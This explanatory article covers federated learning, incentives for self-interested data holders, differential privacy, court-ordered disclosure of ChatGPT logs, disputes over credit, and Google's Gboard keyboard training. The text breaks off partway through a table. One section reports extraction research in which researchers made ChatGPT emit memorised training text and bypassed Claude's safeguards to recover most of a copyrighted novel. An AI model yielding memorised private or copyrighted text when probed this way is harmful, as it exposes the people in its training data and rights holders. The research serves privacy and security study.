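# Machine learning among self-interested data holders: incentives, data exchange and privacy

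## Learning from data that many agents hold

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Usually one company gathers the examples and trains on them in one place. But many useful examples belong to parties that do not want to hand them over, such as hospitals with scans, phone owners with messages and drug companies with test results. Each of these parties is an agent, meaning that it holds data or computing power and acts in its own interest, so it will help train a shared model only if it benefits from doing so. Research on this problem takes its training methods from computer science and uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, to study why agents would take part.

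### How training works

A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For example, a model might take a chest X-ray and output a probability of pneumonia. Training starts from arbitrary parameters. The computer runs the model on X-rays that a doctor has already diagnosed and measures its errors with a single number, the loss. It then calculates the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Subtracting a small multiple of its gradient entry from each parameter lowers the loss, and this multiple is called the step size. If a parameter is 2.00, its gradient entry is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the new value is 2.00 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.95. Training repeats this process thousands of times or more.

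More examples generally give a better model, but each one helps less than the one before. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, start from a standard bound in learning theory. When some model of the chosen kind fits the truth exactly, the number of examples that suffices is roughly proportional to one divided by the tolerated error. If one batch of X-rays gets the error down to 10%, reaching 5% can take a second batch of the same size, and reaching 2.5% can take two more.

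The source of the examples also matters. The same researchers trained a classifier on a fixed number of handwriting samples from two sources, varying the share from each, and repeated this 100 times. The classifier's loss on one source's handwriting fell steadily as that source's share of the training set grew. Similarly, a children's hospital would get more from a thousand X-rays of children than from a thousand X-rays of pensioners.

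### Three arrangements for ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals each hold a few thousand labelled X-rays, and each would like a better pneumonia model than it could train alone.

In centralised training, every hospital copies its X-rays to one operator, perhaps a university or one of the ten hospitals. The operator trains a model on all the X-rays and sends it to the hospitals. Each hospital sends its data only once, but the operator sees every image, and nothing in the technology prevents it from using them later for something else.

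In federated learning the X-rays stay where they are and a server coordinates the work. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google coined the term in 2016, for training on phones. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round, one cycle of the process, into five steps:

1. The server picks the agents that will take part.
2. These agents download the current model and a training program.
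3. Each agent trains on its own data and computes an update, the resulting change to the model's parameters.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them, usually by averaging.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round begins.

The simplest update is a gradient. In federated averaging, the common version, each agent takes many small gradient steps before sending an update, which reduces the number of communication rounds. The server's operator receives no X-rays, but it sees each of the ten hospitals' updates every round unless they use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only their sum. Every hospital sees the shared model as it develops.

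A federation of organisations, such as hospitals, differs greatly from a federation of phones. Avent and colleagues estimate that a federation of organisations has 2 to 100 members, which are nearly always online and can join every round. A federation of phones may have billions of devices. Its server picks 50 to 5,000 of them for each round, and 5% or more of those are likely to drop out midway. Most phones contribute to a given task only once. Training one model this way takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

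Peer-to-peer learning has no server. Each hospital keeps its own copy of the model and is linked to a few neighbours in a network. In each round it takes a training step on its own X-rays and then averages its parameters with its neighbours', so the ten copies gradually converge. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *iDML*, describe two looser forms for devices that meet by chance. In gossip learning, a device receives another's model, merges it with its own, trains the result on its own data and passes it on. In opportunistic collaborative learning, a device sends its model to a neighbour, which trains it on its own data and returns it. The first device then merges the improvement into a model that stays personal to it.

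Peer-to-peer learning removes the central party, which could read every update and whose failure could halt training. Each hospital instead sends its model to its neighbours in the network, where secure aggregation is harder to use. Someone must still choose the model and its settings and fix what breaks, so some trust in a common authority tends to remain.

The arrangements also differ in how much communication they require. With a server, each of N agents downloads the model and uploads an update, which makes 2N transfers a round. If every agent exchanges with every other, there are N × (N − 1) transfers, and *Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) compares this quadratic growth with the linear growth for a server. *FIRMA* (2026), which proposes a method for learning around a ring, calculates that a ring requires as much communication as a server, since each agent exchanges models only with its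 two neighbors.

| Model-sized transfers per round | 10 hospitals | 100 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Server | 20 | 200 |
| Ring, one pass | 20 | 200 |
| Ring, N/2 passes | 100 | 10,000 |
| Every pair | 90 | 9,900 |

The third row is there because contributions spread slowly around a ring. After one pass, a hospital has received contributions only from its neighbours, and in a ring of ten a contribution takes five passes to reach the far side. A model with ten million parameters at four bytes each takes up 40 megabytes, so ten hospitals that each send it to a server and receive it back would move 800 megabytes a round, or 800 gigabytes over a thousand rounds. That could be more or less than sending the X-rays once, depending on how many there are.

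### Why an agent might refuse

All three arrangements depend on the hospitals wanting to take part, and each hospital has reasons not to. Collecting data costs money, especially when an expert must label them. Typed text needs no separate labelling, because the next word a person types is the label. Training and communication take computing power, bandwidth and staff time. Patients lose some privacy, and the hospital bears the legal and reputational risk. A better model may also help other hospitals that compete for the same patients.

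An agent's utility puts these on one scale:

*utility = benefit from the model − costs + any payment*

Researchers define an agent's payoff differently. In *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026) write it as b(t) − c·x, where x is the number of examples the agent collects, c is the cost of each, and t is the total it can access, including what others share. The curve b flattens as t grows because returns diminish. Procaccia and colleagues set the benefit to one if the model reaches the agent's accuracy target and zero otherwise. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) omits the benefit and uses payment minus cost, which suits a phone owner training a model that only somebody else needs. None of these formulas includes the harm an agent suffers when a competitor gets stronger, so they fit hospitals in different cities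 better than two on the same street.

The following example illustrates the remaining definitions. Suppose t thousand records are worth 20√t thousand dollars to each of the ten hospitals, and each record costs $2 to collect. A hospital working alone collects records until the next thousand would add less value than the $2,000 they cost. It stops at 25,000 records, which are worth $100,000 and cost $50,000, leaving $50,000.

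Now suppose the ten hospitals agree to share all their records with each other. A rule like this, which sets what each agent receives for what it contributes, is called a mechanism. Each hospital still stops collecting when the next thousand records are worth less than $2,000 to it, which happens when the ten have 25,000 records in total. So together they collect only as many as one would have collected alone. If they split the work evenly, each collects 2,500 records and nets $95,000. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no hospital gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

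This outcome is poor because welfare, the sum of all agents' benefits minus all their costs, is only $950,000. If each hospital collected 250,000 records, each would net $500,000 and welfare would be $5 million. But each hospital would have an incentive to abandon that plan. A hospital that quietly collected nothing would still have 2.25 million records from the other nine, worth about $949,000 to it at no cost, which would nearly double its gain. Benefiting from the joint model while contributing little or nothing is called free-riding.

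Splitting the 25,000 records evenly is also only one of many equilibria. In another, one hospital collects all 25,000 and the other nine collect none. The collector nets $50,000, the same as it would have alone, so this outcome satisfies individual rationality, the condition that no agent does worse by taking part than by training alone. Individual rationality therefore rules out exploitation in a strict sense but permits a great deal of unfairness. *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (2025) studies a stronger condition, under which no group of agents could do better by leaving together and trading among themselves.

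When the agents' data differ, the waste can take another form. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, adapted here to two hospitals, each hospital mainly sees a different one of two diseases and sees the other in only 2% of its cases, but both need a model that recognises both. If each labels a single case, the pool contains both diseases about 96% of the time. If one contributes nothing, the other must keep labelling until the disease it rarely sees turns up, which takes about fifty cases on average. This too is a Nash equilibrium, since the idle hospital has no reason to start labelling and the other cannot stop without missing its target. Their other examples show that even the best equilibrium can require more labelling than cooperation by a factor that grows without limit as the accuracy target tightens, and that sometimes no equilibrium exists in unrandomised choices.

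### Putting a number on privacy

Of the costs in the utility formula, loss of privacy is the hardest to price. Differential privacy is the standard attempt to measure it. The idea is to add random noise to a computation so that its output would look nearly the same without any one person's data. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, who blogs as Ted, in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, gives the definition this way. A process A is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's data, and for every possible output O,

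P[A(D₁) = O] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D₂) = O]

Here P is probability and e^ε is the exponential function. When ε is near zero, e^ε is near 1, and the output hardly depends on whether that person took part. A smaller ε therefore means stronger privacy and usually more noise.

A survey about illegal drug use illustrates the formula. Each respondent flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully; on tails they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user answers yes 75% of the time and a non-user 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, which is about e^1.1, so the survey has an epsilon of about 1.1. With enough respondents, the researcher can subtract the expected number of random yes answers and estimate how common drug use is, but a single yes is only weak evidence that the respondent uses drugs.

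Epsilon limits how much an observer's belief can change, because the output can multiply or divide the odds by at most e^ε. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient's X-ray was in the training set. With an epsilon of 1.1, the published model can shift that estimate to anywhere between about 25% and 75%. With an epsilon of 5, the odds can grow 148-fold, which can raise a 10% estimate to 94%. The formal guarantee is weak at that level, though it is a worst-case bound and a real attacker may learn much less.

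Three properties matter for the hospitals:

- Losses add up. Two releases at epsilon 1 cost at most epsilon 2 together, and a federation that shows its members a new model every round makes hundreds of releases. Many systems use sharper accounting and a slightly looser guarantee, which adds a tiny constant, delta, to the right-hand side of the formula.
- The guarantee usually covers one person. For a group of a thousand patients the bound is a thousand times larger, so an epsilon of 0.01 per patient becomes 10 for the group. A hospital that wants to hide a fact about its whole intake, such as how many of its patients have pneumonia, needs a guarantee that treats the entire hospital as the unit.
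- Facts about people in general are outside it. If the model shows that smokers have worse lungs, an insurer can apply that to a smoker who never set foot in any of the ten hospitals.

The amount of noise also depends on who adds it. A server that the hospitals trust can add it once, to the combined update. If they trust nobody, each must add enough to protect itself, and with ten hospitals the total noise is about three times as large as what the server would add. Peer-to-peer learning usually has no trusted party, and Avent and colleagues note that adding noise locally often greatly reduces accuracy.

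### Where the data sit and what leaks out

Records that stay inside a hospital can still be exposed by the updates it sends out, because those updates are calculated from the records and can retain traces of them. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, 2024) reviews the attacks that exploit this and reports that keeping data local has failed to keep them private in a wide variety of settings.

*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a review from Google, separates two principles: data minimisation, under which each party receives as little as the task requires, and data anonymisation, under which the output does not depend noticeably on any one person. According to the review, the systems of 2017 to 2020 minimised data by keeping it on phones and sending the server only narrow updates, but they offered no mathematical guarantee of anonymisation. From 2021, cryptography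 and sealed hardware could hide individual updates from the operator, and added noise gave formal guarantees for the finished model. These changes greatly affected what the operator and the public could learn from the data, even though it stayed on the phones throughout.

An operator can also collect raw data and still learn less than the server in a plain federation would. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest system for Google's phone keyboard, in which phones upload the raw training data in encrypted form. Only a trusted execution environment can decrypt the data. This is a sealed area of a server's processor that hides its memory from the machine's owner and can prove which program it is running. The key goes only to programs that Google listed in a public log before the upload, so outsiders can check that those programs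 add the promised noise. Google's engineers receive only the noisy results. The protection depends on the hardware, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted execution environments have known security limitations.

This system is not federated learning under the definition that Avent and colleagues gave in 2019, which requires raw data to stay with the agent. Google's engineers still call it federated learning, under a definition they proposed in 2024. That definition requires that agents keep control over their data, which programs may use them and how anonymous the results must be, but it does not specify where the data are stored.

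## What central providers hold: chat logs and memorised text

An operator that trains a model centrally holds both the data it gathered and the trained model. A court can order the operator to hand over the data, and a determined user can sometimes make the model repeat parts of them. Both have happened to OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Two disputes over scientific credit in 2026 suggest that central collection can also cause problems when data owners only suspect that a provider has used their work.

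### Court orders for ChatGPT conversations

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI for copying its articles to train models. Other news publishers and a group of book authors have similar cases before the same federal court in New York. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeats their articles to users. The evidence was in OpenAI's logs of what users typed and what the chatbot answered.

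OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered the company to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered people on the free and ordinary paid plans and most developers who build on its models. It did not cover large companies and universities on special plans. It also did not cover developers whose contracts bar OpenAI from storing any of their prompts and answers, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

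The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), agreed by the two sides in the Southern District of New York, ended OpenAI's duty to keep new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to store the logs it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

The publishers and OpenAI also disputed which chats OpenAI must hand over. The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search that sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' articles. In its objection to the court, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers themselves expected only 0.001% to 0.006% of chats to be relevant, or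 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million chat logs in November 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. *When Chats Become Evidence* (National Law Review, 2026) explains the reasoning. OpenAI's defence is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Chats that copy nothing may still be relevant to that defence by helping to show what people use ChatGPT for. The judges thought three safeguards protected users well enough: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting who may use the data. Stein also rejected a comparison with a case about secretly recorded phone calls, because ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily. On that reasoning, people who give records to an operator for one purpose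 have a weaker objection when a court orders their disclosure for another.

OpenAI ran the chats through software that strips out names, passwords and other private information. Only the publishers' outside lawyers and their technical consultants may read the result, under controls that limit copying and printing. OpenAI argued that these measures were not enough. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. Stripping names does not give the kind of guarantee that differential privacy does, since a chat about a rare illness in a small town may identify its author even with every name removed.

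Removing more text can make chat logs less useful. In December 2025 OpenAI delivered the sample with over 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per chat. Wang called it unusable, and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026.

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million de-identified chats, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*). In a motion of 9 July, the publishers alleged that OpenAI had possessed 78 million of these chats since June 2023 while telling the court that it could not readily search its logs (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also accused it of deleting billions of chats after the lawsuit began, some of them after the May 2025 order, and of replacing about a tenth of the 20 million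 sample with other chats. They asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample. OpenAI had previously denied wrongdoing in the dispute (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and it was still relying on the sample in October. On 2 November 2026 the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on whether the training was lawful (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

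OpenAI's rival Anthropic is in the same position, having agreed to hand over five million user records in a lawsuit brought by music publishers. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law in *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data in the first place. Centrally stored data can also be exposed without a lawsuit. A security flaw at Neon, an app that paid people for recordings of their phone calls, left those recordings open to other users.

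If the ten hospitals from the first section used federated learning, a judge could still order any of them to produce its own records. But a litigant who wanted everyone's X-rays would have to pursue all ten hospitals, because the server's operator would hold only model updates. In the ChatGPT case, orders to a single company covered the conversations of millions of people who were not parties to the lawsuit.

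### Training text in the finished model

A model can retain text even after the logs are deleted. A language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. If a passage appears many times in the training data, training can push the probability of each next token close to one, which researchers call "memorisation". A user who supplies the opening may then get the rest, and recovering text this way is called "extraction".

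*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test. The researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a training document and checks whether it produces the other 50. Even a model that gives each correct token a probability of 99% will produce all 50 only about 61% of the time (0.99^50). At 90% per token, it will do so about 0.5% of the time, so an attacker would need roughly 200 attempts. At 50%, it would practically never happen. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings that larger models memorise more and that models memorise repeated text more.

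Milad Nasr and colleagues showed in 2023 that a commercial chatbot could leak memorised training text. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages from ChatGPT. In their strongest setting, over 5% of ChatGPT's output was copied word for word from its training data in runs of at least 50 tokens. Their method made it emit training text about 150 times as often as in normal conversation. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave as a helpful assistant, which had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

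Newer research found that some models with public parameters had memorised certain copyrighted books almost completely. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) then tested four commercial models, since superseded, and measured how much of a book each returned in long, nearly word-for-word blocks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel and xAI's Grok 3 returned 70.3%, both without the researchers having to bypass any safeguard. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned as much as 95.8% of a book after they bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took far more attempts and stopped at 4.0%. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures cannot be used to rank the four companies.

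A model's output can match its training text even if the model has not memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that capable models will repeat almost any text a user gives them, including text they were not trained on. A sound test therefore compares training passages with similar passages from outside the training set. This objection hardly applies to the book results, because the researchers asked the models to continue the text and got back most of a novel.

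The results are harder to apply to private records. A famous novel is close to the worst case for memorisation because copies and quotations of it appear all over the web, whereas a patient's X-ray report might appear in the training data only once. Appearing once lowers the risk, but the earliest extraction studies still recovered some rare and sensitive text.

Extraction in ordinary use is much less common. OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word copies in the 20 million sampled chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a summary of the company's brief of 23 October. The publishers dispute how well the sample represents ChatGPT's use, for the reasons in their July motion. Even if OpenAI's figure is right, most of the people it covers were not trying to extract anything. The rate might matter to a publisher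 worried about lost readers, but a hospital has to worry about even one person deliberately trying to extract data.

### Taking data out of a trained model

When an agent withdraws its data, the operator can delete the files quickly. Removing the data's influence from the model is harder, because every later training step started from parameters the data had already changed.

A model with one parameter shows why it is difficult to remove a record's influence after training. Suppose the parameter starts at 2.00, the step size is 0.1, and the gradient for each record is the parameter minus that record's value. Record A has a value of 1, so its gradient is 1 and the parameter falls to 1.90. Record B has a value of 3, so its gradient is −1.10 and the parameter rises to 2.01. If A's owner withdraws, the operator might try to undo A's step by adding back 0.10, which gives 2.11. Training on B alone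 would have given 2.10. The correction is off by 0.01 after one later step, and the error grows with each further step. Real models have billions of parameters and train for many thousands of steps, and operators seldom keep a record of what each example contributed.

The only sure way to remove a record is to train again without it. For a large model that means repeating most of the original expense, and an operator with thousands of contributors could not do it each time one left. The alternatives all give something up:

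- The operator can train parts of the model on separate sets of data and discard the part that used the withdrawn set, as the FlexOlmo language models allow. It has to plan for this before training, and parts that learn separately may learn less.
- It can continue training in a way that discourages the model from producing the unwanted text. This is cheap, but it is hard to tell whether the text has gone. ChatGPT in 2023 rarely repeated training text in conversation either, until Nasr's team found the right method.
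- It can filter the output, as OpenAI does for protected text. The parameters stay as they were, so the filter protects nothing if someone steals or publishes the model.
- It can train with differential privacy, so that no record has much influence to begin with, usually at some cost in accuracy.

A promise to delete data is therefore worth much more before training than after it. An agent deciding whether to contribute records for training faces a nearly irreversible choice.

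### Disputes over unpublished work

In autumn 2026, researchers who had used AI tools in their work questioned discoveries that the tools' providers announced soon afterwards. On 23 September, Anthropic reported in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model Claude had found a new group of enzymes in DNA databases with only high-level direction from its scientists. The enzymes sit beside repeated stretches of DNA, a pattern that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing.

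A team at the University of Copenhagen had been working on something similar to Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery and had shared its unpublished results with Claude. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported for CNN that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the university, called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them.

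The other dispute concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to a famous open problem about these equations. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, said OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denied having seen it. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the solution was published, and the company said those prompts could not have influenced its model, as Live Science reported that month.

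Neither case shows that a provider used anyone's data. Researchers often reach the same result independently, especially on well-known problems, so a provider could publish something very similar to a user's work without having looked at it.

Suspicion can be enough to stop people sharing, however. Suppose an AI tool would save a laboratory $5,000 of work on a finding that is worth $200,000 if it publishes first. The laboratory would expect to lose money on average by using the tool if it thought there was more than a 2.5% chance that doing so would let someone else publish first. The true chance may be zero, but the laboratory cannot inspect the provider's systems and has to act on its own estimate. If the finding were worth only $10,000, it would use the tool unless it put the chance above 50%. Distrust therefore keeps out the most valuable data first, and a provider could gather plenty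 of routine material without noticing what was missing.

A provider's denial that it used the data is weak evidence, since it would issue one either way. Evidence that outsiders can check is stronger, such as the public log of approved programs in Google's keyboard system. A tamper-proof record of which employees opened which chats would be another example.

### What central collection has in its favour

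Most agents who send data to a central provider never face a court order or a credit dispute, and providers offer them real protection. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and consumers can switch off training on their chats. It stored the chats covered by the preservation order separately, where only a small, audited legal and security team could access them. The order triggered an exception for legal obligations in OpenAI's 30-day deletion rule, but it did not affect contracts under which OpenAI stored nothing.

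Pooled data are also easier to use. Each agent sends its records only once, and the operator can train on one large cluster of fast computers, so one hospital's slow connection doesn't hold up the rest. The operator can also inspect the data, correct bad labels and find out why the model fails on certain patients, which is difficult when nobody may see the examples.

Central collection can help with privacy. An operator that sees every record can remove duplicates, which reduces memorisation. Ten hospitals treating some of the same patients may not know they hold the same scans. If the hospitals trust the operator, it can also reach the same level of differential privacy with less noise than they would need separately. These advantages help explain why the strongest public models come from companies that train centrally.

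OpenAI says in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) that it is working on encrypting messages on the user's own device, and that this would keep chats private even from the company. OpenAI would then have no readable copy to give a court, but it also could not train on those chats in the ordinary way.

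## Google's phone keyboard: training without collecting the typing

Gboard is Google's keyboard app for phones. By 2019 it had more than a billion installs and supported over 600 language varieties. As a person types, small language models correct mistakes, complete words and suggest the next one. The best training data for these models is what people type, which includes private messages and sometimes passwords. Public text such as Wikipedia is a poor substitute because few people write to their friends in that style. Gboard became one of the first products to use federated learning, and Google's engineers have since published figures for each version of the system.

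### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the algorithm that Gboard adopted, federated averaging. One round goes like this:

1. The server picks some of the available phones and sends each the current parameters, w.
2. Phone k divides its nₖ training sentences into small batches. For each batch b it takes one gradient step, w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b), where η is the step size and ∇ℓ(w; b) is the gradient of the loss on that batch.
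3. The phone may go through all its sentences several times. It then sends back the parameters it has reached, wₖ.
4. The server averages the results, giving phones with more sentences more weight:

new w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here n is the total number of sentences on the chosen phones. Suppose a model's only parameter starts the round at 2.00. A phone with 300 sentences moves it to 1.80 and a phone with 100 sentences moves it to 2.20. The new value is (300 × 1.80 + 100 × 2.20) / 400 = 1.90. In practice phones send only the change, −0.20 or +0.20, because changes compress better than whole models.

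If each phone took a single step on all its data, this would be ordinary gradient descent on everyone's sentences. Taking many steps before reporting back reduces communication, but it is riskier because the average of several good models can be a bad one. When McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers from different random starting parameters, the average of the two was far worse than either. The average was better than either when both started from the same parameters, so federated averaging sends every phone the same model at the start of each round.

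### Computing more to communicate less

A phone holds little data and has a fast processor, so a few extra passes over its sentences take almost no time. Its connection is the bottleneck, and McMahan and colleagues assumed uploads of one megabyte a second or less. To find out how many rounds the extra passes would save, they simulated the phones and counted the rounds each method needed to reach the same accuracy.

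| Task | Rounds with one step per phone | Rounds with federated averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Next word in social media posts | 820 | 35 |
| Next letter in Shakespeare, one role per phone | 3,906 | 41 |
| Handwritten digits, shuffled among phones | 626 | 18 |
| Handwritten digits, about two digits per phone | 483 | 173 |

In the last row, the hard case, most phones had examples of only two of the ten digits, so local training changed their models in conflicting ways. Some settings with extra local work took 1,000 rounds, twice as many as the simple method. On Shakespeare, a very large number of local passes could also make training stall or diverge. Extra local computing therefore helps up to a point, and that point comes sooner when agents' data differ more.

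Google's engineers described a real training run in *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018). Their next-word model had 1.4 million parameters, or 5.6 megabytes at four bytes each. Training took 3,000 rounds with up to 500 phones in each, about 1.5 million phones in total. A phone that took part once downloaded 5.6 megabytes and uploaded the same amount, so the whole run moved about 17 terabytes. If each phone had taken only one step per round, and training had needed 23 times as many rounds, as in the first row of the table, the run would have taken about 70,000 rounds and moved nearly 400 terabytes.

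Those figures leave out compression, which shrinks the uploads, and some overheads. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, explain that the server invites 30% more phones than it needs, since 6% to 10% drop out and others are too slow. Each phone also downloads a training program about as large as the model.

Sending the text itself would have taken about a thousandth as much data as sending the updates. The phones trained on 600 million sentences, or roughly 15 gigabytes at about four words each. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that updates can be larger than the raw data and described this as a possible tradeoff for better privacy. The 17 terabytes of updates still averaged only 11 megabytes for each of the 1.5 million phones, about the size of a few photographs.

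The federated model was about as good as one that Google trained centrally on 7.5 billion sentences from people who had agreed to share snippets of their typing. In tests on phones, the federated model's first suggestion was right 15.8% of the time and the central model's 15.0%, with margins of error of 0.3 and 0.5 points. Users clicked on the two models' suggestions equally often. The comparison wasn't exact, because the training methods differed, but the central model did no better despite having far more data. Its snippets were cut short and came only from Google's own apps, whereas the phones held whole sentences from every app. The federated run took four or five days, about seven times as long as training a comparable model in a data centre.

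### Adding up updates without seeing them

An update can reveal what the phone's owner typed. Many language models have parameters for each word in the vocabulary, and some of these change only if the owner used that word. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) recovered typed words from updates to Gboard's own next-word model. But federated averaging needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation lets the server compute that sum without seeing the individual updates.

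*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a version based on random masks that cancel when the updates are added together. Suppose Ana's update is 5, Ben's is 3 and Chloe's is 7, and all sums wrap around at 100, the way a clock wraps around at 12. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

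| Phone | Update | Ana–Ben mask (40) | Ana–Chloe mask (25) | Ben–Chloe mask (60) | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | +40 | +25 | | 70 |
| Ben | 3 | −40 | | +60 | 23 |
| Chloe | 7 | | −25 | −60 | 22 |

Chloe's total is −78, which wraps around to 22. The server adds 70, 23 and 22 to get 115, which wraps around to 15, the true sum of the updates. Each number on its own is random, so the server learns nothing about Chloe's 7 from the 22. A real update has millions of entries, and each pair of phones generates a mask for every entry from one short shared secret.

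Phones often drop out midway, which leaves masks uncancelled. If Chloe's phone loses its connection, the server has 70 + 23 = 93 when it should have 8. So that the server can correct the total, every phone splits its secrets into pieces at the start and gives one to each of the others. If enough phones stay connected, they can hand over their pieces of Chloe's secrets. The server uses these to work out that the leftover masks add up to 85, then subtracts them.

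This repair would let a dishonest server falsely report that Chloe had dropped out, collect her masks and unmask the 22 it had already received. To prevent this, each phone adds a second, private mask and splits that into pieces too. For any given phone, the survivors will reveal pieces of the shared masks or of the private one, but never both. The server can remove the shared masks of a phone that dropped out or the private mask of a phone that finished, but at least one mask always covers each individual update. More than half the phones must finish if the server is curious but follows the rules, and more than two thirds if it may lie about who dropped out.

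A server could still impersonate phones by tampering with their first messages, which it passes along because phones cannot contact each other directly. Bonawitz and colleagues accepted this risk in 2016 because the code for that first step is small enough for outsiders to audit.

Secure aggregation has been hard to use at scale. The server's work grows with the square of the number of phones, which limited early versions to groups of a few hundred phones. The server could see each group's total and added these totals together. By 2023, Google's engineers had launched more than twenty private language models for Gboard but had trained only two with secure aggregation, which noticeably slowed training. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* attributes the difficulty to phones having to stay online through several exchanges of messages, and proposes a version in which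 each phone sends one message.

### Clipping and noise

Secure aggregation hides who contributed what, but Google still uses the sum to train a model that it sends to every user, and that model might memorise a rare phrase. Google guards against this with differential privacy, which *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes in two steps.

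The first step, clipping, limits how much any one phone can change the model. Each phone measures the length of its update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the length is above a limit, the phone scales the whole update down to that limit. With a limit of 5, an update of (6, 8) has length 10 and becomes (3, 4). The phones also count equally in the average, however much their owners type.

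In the second step, the server adds random noise to every entry of the sum. Xu and colleagues set the noise's standard deviation to seven times the clipping limit. They settled on a limit of 5 for British English, so the standard deviation was 35. They averaged over 6,500 phones, which reduced the noise in each entry of the average to about 0.005. This noise hides a single phone's contribution, which can move the average by at most 0.0008, but not a change shared by thousands of phones.

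This method depends mainly on having many phones. Xu and colleagues compared training with 500 phones a round at a noise setting of 0.54 and with 6,500 phones a round at a setting of 7. The average had the same amount of noise in both cases and the models were about equally accurate, but the noise hiding each phone was 13 times larger with 6,500 phones. If ten hospitals used the setting of 7, their average would have 650 times as much noise as the average from 6,500 phones, which would probably ruin the model.

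The privacy guarantee weakens each time a phone takes part in training. The usual way of calculating it requires the server to choose phones at random, which Google can't do because phones are available only at certain times. Xu and colleagues used an algorithm that adds noise to the running total of all rounds, so that the guarantee depends on how often a phone takes part and how long it waits in between. A timer kept each phone out of training for two to six days after it contributed.

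They reported epsilon for seven models that re-rank candidate words as people type. Four of them show the range:

| Model | Estimated phones | Rounds | Epsilon | Change in words corrected | Change in typing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 6.6 million | 870 | 5.13 | −0.72% | +0.34% |
| French | 2.8 million | 1,300 | 7.31 | −1.83% | +0.67% |
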